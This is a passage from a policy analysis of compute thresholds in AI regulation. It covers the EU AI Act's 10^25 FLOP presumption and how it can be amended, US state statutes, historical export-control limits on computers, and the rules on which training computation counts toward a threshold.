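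The advice fits the formula for following the frontier almost exactly. At g = 4.5, a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023 should reach 10^26 after about 18 months, in June 2025. A single tenfold increase is therefore enough for only a year and a half. By the same formula, 10^26 would now be nine times too low, and a regulator following the frontier today would need a threshold closer to 10^27. The case for 10^26 was therefore stronger when the advice was given than it is now.

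The advice fits the other goal, covering the top 10 to 20 models, less well. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with numerical estimates, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Even if all eight models without estimates also exceeded it, the total would be ten. To cover ten of the 25 in mid-2025, the threshold would have had to be about 3.5 × 10^25. Powers of ten are easy to remember, but moving the threshold from one to the next can take a regulator from covering too many models to covering too few.

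The opposing argument is that models below the threshold are becoming more capable. If e is 3, a developer can now use 10^24 FLOP to match a model that needed 2.7 × 10^25 in 2023. The older model would have been in the EU's most heavily regulated class, but the new one is not. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would leave even more capable models out of that class. Anyone mainly concerned about misuse by small groups should want a lower threshold, since these groups can train or modify cheap, capable models themselves.

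Erben and colleagues accept the premise but treat lowering the threshold as a last resort. A lower threshold would cover many older models, unless the law also excluded those developed before a certain date, and it would put duties on universities and small companies. They would rather deal with capable small models through other rules, and the Commission can already designate individual models below the threshold. This approach depends on the Commission finding those models. Developers don't have to notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so it would have to search for them itself or rely on tips.

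Heim and Koessler also see a case for raising the threshold if tests show that models just above it are harmless, and for lowering it in response to more hostile actors or weaker institutions. Growth rates don't measure any of these things, so a regulator can use the formulas to work out how far out of date its old threshold is, but not to settle where the new one should be.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

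All of this assumes that training compute is still a reasonable guide to what a model can do. The evidence for this is good for pretraining over a wide range of scales. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI data on 231 language models, in which models with larger training runs clearly predict the next token better. But the benchmark-based estimates described above are not independent evidence, because they assume the relationship being tested.

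Later training weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler estimate that these methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If efficiency triples each year (e = 3), a 20-fold gain equals about 2.7 years of progress. Erben and colleagues give an example from school mathematics, where models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of the problems on a standard test. With well-chosen synthetic data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% for about 2% more compute. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly outside the subject they were trained on, so this gain was in one skill rather than in general ability.

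OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are a more worrying comparison because both are general models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. But o3 scored 149 on capability, while GPT-4o scored 127. The difference is largely due to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. The EU's cumulative measure includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it counts every operation equally, however much it adds to capability.

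The data on loss come from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures to encourage developers to agree on common limits. Loss, also called log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for the AI evaluator METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability given to the right token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

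Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently, and the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed. If most of the change came from bigger training runs, g has risen and a threshold that follows the frontier needs to go up sooner. If most of it came from better methods, e has risen and models below the threshold are catching up faster.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up by applying two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If so, the years before 2026 were unusually slow, and comparing 2026 with them exaggerates the acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes from the earlier data that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved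 in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also mentions that the test sample is small and that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected the scores. The catch-up explanation seems the most likely so far, but it doesn't rule out faster progress in methods as well.

Pretraining loss and capability have not moved together over this period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, dates the change to mid-to-late 2024, when the rate of improvement roughly doubled. OpenAI's models led that change while the company's pretraining loss was barely moving.

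In 2026, by contrast, loss fell quickly while two indices of capability stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output. The explanation comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

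These mismatches are more of a problem for limits based on loss than for compute thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Cumulative compute includes it, but no measure of training includes the computation used to run a model.

Computation at the time of use is growing in importance. A model can try a problem many times, or reason for longer, and get a better answer without further training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 if the model did enough computation when used. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That is right if "determines" means nothing else matters, but a threshold only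 needs the two to be related. Extra computation also costs money with each use, while training is a one-time expense, so a small model used this way may be too expensive for many purposes. The cost is falling, though. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Erben and colleagues wrote that compute thresholds would become useless if developers kept the same pretrained model and improved it through later training with little extra compute, because capability would rise while total compute hardly changed. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. OpenAI's figures now suggest that the company was doing something close to it at the time, although nobody outside the company knows how much compute its later training used.

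The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably still covered the models that resulted. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and lists o3 as above 10^25 too. It is much less certain that a threshold of 10^26 would have covered o3. If o3 started from a base model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4o, its later training would have had to use another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.6 times as much as the base model, to reach 10^26. If it used less, the higher threshold would not have covered one of the most capable models of its day.

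## Who can change a compute threshold, and what they have done so far

In the EU, officials can change the compute threshold within months without new legislation. In the American states, the threshold is written into statute, so changing it normally requires a new law. By December 2026, nobody had changed any of these thresholds.

| Threshold | Who can change it | When a change takes effect | Changes so far |
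|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Normally three to six months after the Commission notifies them | None |
| California SB 53 | The legislature and governor, after yearly recommendations from a state department | Usually the following January 1 | None |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | The legislature and governor | On the date in the amending act | New York rewrote the conditions around the number but kept the number |
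| US Executive Order 14110 | The Commerce Department | When its regulation took effect | None before the order's revocation |

### The EU's presumption and how to rebut it

Article 51 of the AI Act sets out two routes by which a general-purpose model can enter the EU's systemic-risk class. The first is for models with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that at least match those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that any model above the compute threshold has them.

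The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, so the Commission doesn't have to test a model before the duties apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will pass it. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

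Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, explains that the Commission's guidelines let providers base these arguments on the model's capabilities. But a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP knows before it starts that the model will pass the threshold, so the notification is due before there is a finished model to test. At that point the developer can only offer forecasts of the model's capabilities.

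The right to rebut becomes more valuable as the largest models use more compute. If they now use about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, as the growth formula suggests, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP used about a 45th as much. Its provider could plausibly argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission could update the rule one model at a time by accepting such arguments. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators did not expect this to become routine, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

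Another difficulty is that a model that entered the class through the compute threshold could stay there long after better ones have overtaken it, unless the Commission raises the threshold or finds another way to remove it. If the Commission designated a model by an individual decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. Article 52 contains no similar right for models that entered through the threshold.

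### Designating a model below the threshold

Under the second route, Article 51(1)(b), the Commission decides that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first group. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. It can also designate a model that presents systemic risk if the provider should have notified the Commission and didn't.

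Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the seven criteria that the Commission must take into account. The first four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Cost, training time or energy use can substitute for a missing compute figure. The other three are the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission adds in its FAQ that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

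Like the override in US minerals law, this power lets officials include something that the standard test misses. The Commission has to work from published criteria, while the American override needs only another agency's determination. However, Annex XIII doesn't weight the criteria, and the only number it attaches to them is the 10,000 business users. The European Court of Auditors criticised the list of strategic raw materials for the same weakness. A developer with a capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP may not be able to tell from the seven criteria whether to expect a designation.

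The Commission does not appear to have publicly confirmed any designation based on capability. The scientific panel is also new, and held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, which should let outsiders see how it uses its power to designate models, though it may withhold trade secrets.

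### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51(3) gives the European Commission both the power and the duty to amend the thresholds, stating that it "shall adopt delegated acts" when changes are necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes the number as an "initial threshold" that should change over time.

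Both texts give the same two examples of reasons to change the threshold: algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while better hardware is a reason to raise it because frontier models can then be trained with more compute. The reference to the state of the art suggests that the threshold should follow the frontier, but the Commission could defend a change in either direction.

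The Commission has to amend the compute threshold only "when necessary", and it decides when that is. No date is set for this, though the Commission must review the AI Act's list of high-risk uses every year. The Critical Raw Materials Act, by contrast, sets a fixed date for reviewing its lists but does not let the Commission change the cut-offs.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states and usually publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adoption, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act but not edit it. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to do so, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

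These waiting periods are short for EU law but long compared with the growth of training compute. At the middle estimate of 4.5-fold growth a year, the frontier moves in three months by a factor of

4.5^0.25 ≈ 1.5

and in six months by

4.5^0.5 ≈ 2.1

If the Commission chose the right number when it adopted the act, that number could be half what it should be by the time the act took effect. The Commission can avoid this by choosing a number suited to that later date, or by writing a schedule of future increases into a single act. Replacing compute with another measure would be harder, because EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and a court might regard the choice of measure as essential.

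Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged. It restated Article 97, which governs delegated acts, but kept the terms that apply to the threshold. The power to change the threshold by delegated act lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes that. Either institution can revoke the power at any time. A revocation would leave the threshold at its current value, and only new legislation could then change it.

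### What the Commission has done since 2024

Work on the threshold began before the duties applied. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre had a pool of experts work on how to classify general-purpose models (JRC, 2025). In one of the pool's six reports, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The work also informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, but guidelines cannot amend the Act, and the threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP.

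In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 30 July 2025, three days before the duties took effect, that the Commission would tell member states about its plans for the threshold on 18 September. It was to do so at a meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives discuss draft delegated acts, among other things. The European Commission's list of Board meetings shows none in September 2025, and the next was on 24 October. A summary of that meeting from ERTICO, a European transport technology organisation, mentions an update on the first months of the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission may have discussed the threshold then or at the December meeting, but it did not change the threshold.

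In February 2026 the compute threshold was back on the Commission's agenda. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note listed work on the systemic-risk criteria, probably those in Annex XIII, among the items to set aside, though it was unclear whether that ruled the work out for 2026. The Commission thus planned to review the threshold before improving the criteria that could catch capable models below it. That order makes sense if the main problem is that too many models are classed as systemic-risk, but less so if the Commission is about to raise the threshold, because more models would then fall below it and depend on the criteria.

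Two months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies. The Commission had also preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. This kept the threshold out of a long political negotiation, but the July 2026 amendment therefore passed without settling it.

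Enforcement therefore began on 2 August 2026 with the threshold from 2023. From that date the Commission's AI Office can demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice" and formal powers as the option when talks are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August.

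In November, three bodies that advise on the Act met within eight days. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office gave the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, an overview of developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later, the AI Board discussed the latest technology and policy, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), and the scientific panel met the following week. The Commission now has bodies that could examine a proposal.

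The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission still describes the threshold as under review. Even if the Commission adopted a new number in December 2026, the change would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

There is a reasonable case for having waited. A change in 2025 would have come just as companies were preparing to comply, and the 10^26 threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended would already be out of date. The AI Office can also focus on the most advanced models without changing the number, and its description of the duties refers to "providers of the most advanced models". But a company whose model is slightly above 10^25 still has the full legal duties and can be fined for ignoring them, so it cannot safely assume that the AI Office will leave it alone.

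### What companies, governments and experts asked for

The EU held a consultation on the guidelines in spring 2025, and some companies used it to ask for a new threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the 10^25 threshold covered more models, and less capable ones, than legislators had intended. It asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 by delegated act, ideally before 2 August 2025. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, so that date was hardly realistic unless both agreed to waive the period.

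The submission also proposed excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data, because developers discard much of that data and cannot easily tell how much compute produced the part they keep. This would have lowered the official total for some models without changing the threshold. The argument about measurement is fair, but Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, so the Commission had little room to agree and kept that compute in the count.

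Another request concerned companies that modify someone else's model. The draft guidelines would have added the compute used for the modification to the compute used for the original model. If a model was trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company could then become the provider of a systemic-risk model, although it had used only about 2% of the total compute. The submission warned that such a company might skip a small safety improvement to stay below the threshold, and might not know how much compute the original developer had used.

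Standard methods for calculating compute would help with some of these disputes, and the submission also called for them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models.

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025. Bertuzzi reported that they wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. Even together, they are far from the qualified majority the Council needs to block a delegated act, so their influence depends on persuading the Commission before it writes one.

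Some safety experts also wanted a higher threshold, for a different reason. The independent chairs who drafted the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. In a statement published with the final version, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. They suggested four remedies: a new threshold, a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, thresholds based partly on capability, and published enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

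The chairs also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They were seeking closer supervision of fewer companies rather than deregulation. Bertuzzi names Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, as a supporter of revising the threshold, so the two reports of expert support overlap.

Companies, the two governments and the chairs all favoured narrowing the class in 2025, and none asked for a lower threshold. The most likely advocates of lowering it are people worried about capable small models, and they have no industry to fund a campaign. Civil society groups have recently concentrated on enforcement. Uuk reports that in November 2026 they urged EU leaders to support applying the Act in full, which does not commit them to a particular threshold.

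### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. The department must recommend whether to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it still covers models at the frontier of AI development. It must do the same for the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", the latter of which includes a $500 million revenue threshold. Its first recommendations are due at the start of January 2027.

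The statute also requires the department to consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and governments. The department should prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether they will be covered. These preferences favour training compute over capability tests. The instruction to keep the definition at the frontier favours a threshold above 10^26, since many large models will probably exceed 10^26 by 2027.

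A new California law usually takes effect on January 1 of the year after it passes. If the department recommends a number in January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year, it will apply from January 2028. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a number that was right when the department chose it would be 4.5 times too low by then. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

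California nearly adopted a faster process under SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that would have let the state's Government Operations Agency reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The veto concerned the bill as a whole and its focus on large models, so it is weak evidence about whether an agency should have this power.

New York took nine months to rewrite such a definition. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the computation had also cost more than $100 million. The amendment signed in March 2026 dropped this condition and introduced the revenue line. The governor had made the changes part of the deal for signing the act, and a revision without that pressure could take much longer. Illinois's act also includes 10^26 in its definition,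 and the ordinary way to change it is for the General Assembly to amend the act.

Because the three states' thresholds match, a single state gains little by raising its own. If California moved to 10^27, a developer that operates in all three states and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would still be covered in New York and Illinois. A state that lowered its threshold would affect such a developer at once. Some developers may therefore prefer a federal rule. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November 2026 that would set a federal floor for AI legislation, and that California unveiled sweeping new safety proposals of its own. SB 53 directs the department to align its recommendations with a federal definition where this fits the law's purposes, so a federal act could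 shape California's threshold.

### The federal threshold that ended before its first update

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, had the most flexible procedure. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the department issued its definition, the threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

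In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting regulation. It kept the threshold for models at 10^26 but raised the networking speed that helped define a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department took comments for about a month but never issued a final regulation. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, fifteen months after it was signed.

The department could have changed the number without Congress, but the arrangement depended on the president keeping the order. The EU's threshold is much harder to abolish because that would require new legislation, although Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to amend it.

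### How open each procedure is

On paper, California's procedure is the most open, because the statute names the groups whose views the department must consider and requires the department to send its recommendations to the legislature, where anyone can then argue for or against a bill. The procedure is also slow, and neither the legislature nor the governor has to follow the recommendations or explain why they didn't.

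Outsiders can comment once the European Commission has a draft, and under Recital 111, the AI Office should involve scientists, industry and civil society. But the Commission alone decides whether to start a review, and nobody has a formal right to demand one. Much of what the public knows about its intentions, including the list of priorities for 2026, comes from reporters. Companies with staff in Brussels can follow these discussions and make their case early, while a university group is more likely to hear about a new threshold when the draft appears.

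The USGS explained why public comments had not changed its 2021 draft list. Without needing a delegated act, the Commission could now similarly publish the requests it has received, its estimate of how many models exceed 10^25, and its reasons for keeping the threshold unchanged during the review.

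## How companies stay under a numerical limit and how regulators respond

A company can avoid the duties triggered by a numerical limit in three ways. It can redesign its product to fall below the limit. This is lawful and complies with the rule, so a regulator who dislikes the result has to change the limit or the measure. The company can also exploit the definition by organising the same work so that part of it doesn't count, in which case the regulator needs a better definition. Or it can report a false figure, or none at all, which calls for checks and fines.

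### US export limits on computer speed

The United States limited exports by computing power long before any AI law existed. In the 1990s a company needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia but could sell slower ones freely, so it had reason to keep its machines below the limit. The limit was on speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas an AI compute threshold applies to a total number of operations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the export limits repeatedly. GAO's *Export Controls* noted that a higher MTOPS score meant greater raw performance in principle, but that the score did not show how fast a machine would do a particular job.

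| Date | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |

The government kept raising the limit as ordinary computers got faster. GAO counted three revisions between 1993 and July 1999, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records the last increase in the old unit, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose 95-fold, which is a yearly factor of

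95^(1/6) ≈ 2.1

That rate is fast for a regulation, though less than half the rate at which training compute has grown. Coordination with allies took longer. According to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), a separate control level that the United States sets by agreement with other governments stayed at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2003.

In a defence act of November 1997, Congress made it harder to raise the export-control threshold for computers. Section 1211 (reproduced in the U.S. Code) required prior approval for exports above 2,000 MTOPS unless the president set another level. As applied in 2006, the act required the president to send Congress a report 60 days before changing the level for countries of concern. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the report had to cover whether foreign suppliers already sold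 computers between the old and new levels, every militarily significant use of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on US security.

GAO repeatedly found the president's reports inadequate, but the limit still rose. In 2006, GAO couldn't tell from the agencies' records why they had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they assessed. It also found that the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers since 2002 with extensive conditions. The president's report did not mention that 28 of them would have needed no licence under the new limit, and so would have carried no conditions.

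The Department of Defense replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too quickly for a complete list, and that computers last only three to six years. GAO answered that a machine too old for the US government could still be useful to another country's military. It added that the president's report had not told Congress that the requirement was impractical. GAO had the better argument, since 60 days' notice is of little use to Congress if the report leaves out what the change would release. A regulator raising a compute threshold could do the equivalent by listing the models the threshold would no longer cover.

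The main limit rose several times, but officials "repeatedly overlooked" a level of 500 MTOPS in a rule on how they process licence applications, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

### Why the government changed the measure

By 2006, MTOPS had become a poor measure of computer performance. The Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls explained that it counted short, simple operations that cheap chips could now do in large numbers for video and sound. This overstated the scientific performance of machines using such chips by up to a factor of two. The formula also treated a collection of ordinary processors much like a vector supercomputer, a specialised machine that was more valuable for weapons research.

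The replacement counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies a machine's peak speed by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. A vector machine therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at

0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second

and any other machine at

0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 trillion

An ordinary machine could thus be three times as fast before its seller needed a licence. The bureau had considered counting processors, or adding memory speed to the formula, but these options posed definition problems or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

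The government was lenient partly because buyers could link many ordinary computers into one powerful cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) notes that the president's report recognised this. By 2006, Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. A limit on each machine couldn't stop buyers from combining machines, so the government concentrated on the specialised equipment it could still control.

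The bureau converted its smaller limits to the new unit by finding a chip that scored about the old limit, calculating that chip's score under the new formula, and rounding up. This kept the coverage of those limits about the same. An old limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the score of an Intel 386 processor, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. Replacing the main measure took longer. People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999, an expert panel met in 2004, and 40 governments agreed on the new formula in December 2005.

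The bureau returned to performance limits in October 2022 and October 2023, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules assume officials can detect chips diverted through third countries, as antimony was, and that buyers can't get the same computing power by renting it or combining weaker chips. The rules themselves don't ensure either condition. A limit on each chip therefore has the same weakness as the earlier limit on each computer. A training compute threshold avoids this weakness because it adds up operations regardless of which chips perform them, but someone has to decide which operations to count.

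### Which computation counts

The European Commission's guidelines tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues had proposed a somewhat narrower definition.

| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts only if the data depend on the current state of the model in training |
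| Generating synthetic data that is public | Excluded | Excluded if others can reuse the data |
| Training the parent model used for distillation | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training existing models whose weights the new model reuses | Counts | Counts, but in some combinations only for the largest model |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |

The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 samples counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may not be able to tell it apart from other public text.

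Compute is least accurate as a measure of capability when a model is distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a very large "parent" model and pass on some of the parent's ability. The compute used to generate private training data this way counts toward the small model's total, but the compute used to train the parent does not. This exclusion is hard to avoid because, as Erben and colleagues explain, nobody can reliably work out how much of a parent's compute ends up as capability in another model. If all of it counted, every model distilled from a parent above 10^25 FLOP would also exceed the threshold, however weak it was. The Commission can better address an unusually capable distilled model by using its power to designate models individually.

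The Commission counts reused weights more strictly than Erben and colleagues propose. Suppose a developer builds one model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, because they think such a combination draws on existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They concede that this could let a developer hide compute. The Commission counts the training of all the weights that go into the model, which prevents this but may overstate what the combination can do.

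A provider also cannot restart the count by releasing an update. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run counts as part of the same model, and the provider should monitor the total compute throughout the model's life. The guidelines also count every floating-point operation equally, at any numerical precision. This suits current methods because models trained with the same number of operations perform about equally well at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, although the 16-bit run takes half the time.

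### An inclusive default

If a rule lists the techniques that count toward a compute threshold, developers have a reason to prefer techniques that aren't listed. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that computation should count by default. In doubtful cases, they would count computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

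They test this on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search possible continuations and only about 10^11 to train on the result. The search produced training examples suited to the system at that moment, so it counts under the second question. A definition that counted only parameter updates would have excluded 99.8% of the computation. Language-model developers are starting to use similar methods, so such a definition could leave out a large share of their computation too.

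At the other extreme is a step in the training of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, which teaches the model to prefer better answers. A second copy of the model has to process the same text, which adds 2N operations per token to the usual 6N. With 150 million tokens, the total is

8 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. Erben and colleagues would spare developers from tracking such steps by not requiring detailed records of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for those records.

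This exemption is generous near the threshold. If a developer's detailed records show 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the untracked remainder is just under 20% of the total, the true total is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues accept errors of this size because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, but for a company this close to the threshold, such an error can determine whether its recorded total falls above or below it.

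An inclusive definition of training compute can also discourage useful methods. Merging two separately trained models adds their compute together, but the result isn't twice as capable. A developer near the threshold might avoid merging just to stay under it, which would be a lawful redesign but wouldn't improve safety.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

The final guidelines don't add the original developer's compute to the modifier's, as the draft had. They compare the two amounts instead. A company that modifies another's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if

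compute for the modification / compute for the original model > 1/3

The fine-tuning company in the industry submission's example, at about 2%, is now far below the limit.

The Commission chose a ratio so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. If a company retrains all of a model's parameters, the compute for the original training and for the retraining both follow the 6ND formula with the same parameter count N, so the compute ratio equals the ratio of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is about 5.2 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore modify this model using more compute than the EU's threshold for an entire systemic-risk model, and normally still not count as a provider.

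The later training of DeepSeek's R1, about 20% of the total, is another useful comparison. It equals a quarter of the compute that came before it:

0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

If a separate company had done that work, the modification would have fallen below the one-third limit, even though it produced a much more capable reasoning model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The fraction is only indicative, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

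A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is currently 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. Because the guidelines define these figures as fractions, they will change along with the main thresholds and won't be overlooked as the 500 MTOPS figure was. The fallback can be much stricter than the normal limit, at about a quarter of it for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore leave the companies that build on its model with a tighter limit.

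Compute may be the wrong measure for modifications. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest comparing a model's behaviour before and after modification, using either its scores across a range of abilities or its answers to individual questions. They treat compute as a proxy that is easier to measure, and call for experiments on how well it predicts changes in behaviour. They see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one, and leave the threshold to policymakers. The one-third figure rests on the Commission's expectation that modifications of that size matter, and the experiments they call for would be the obvious way to test that expectation.

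### Checking a reported figure

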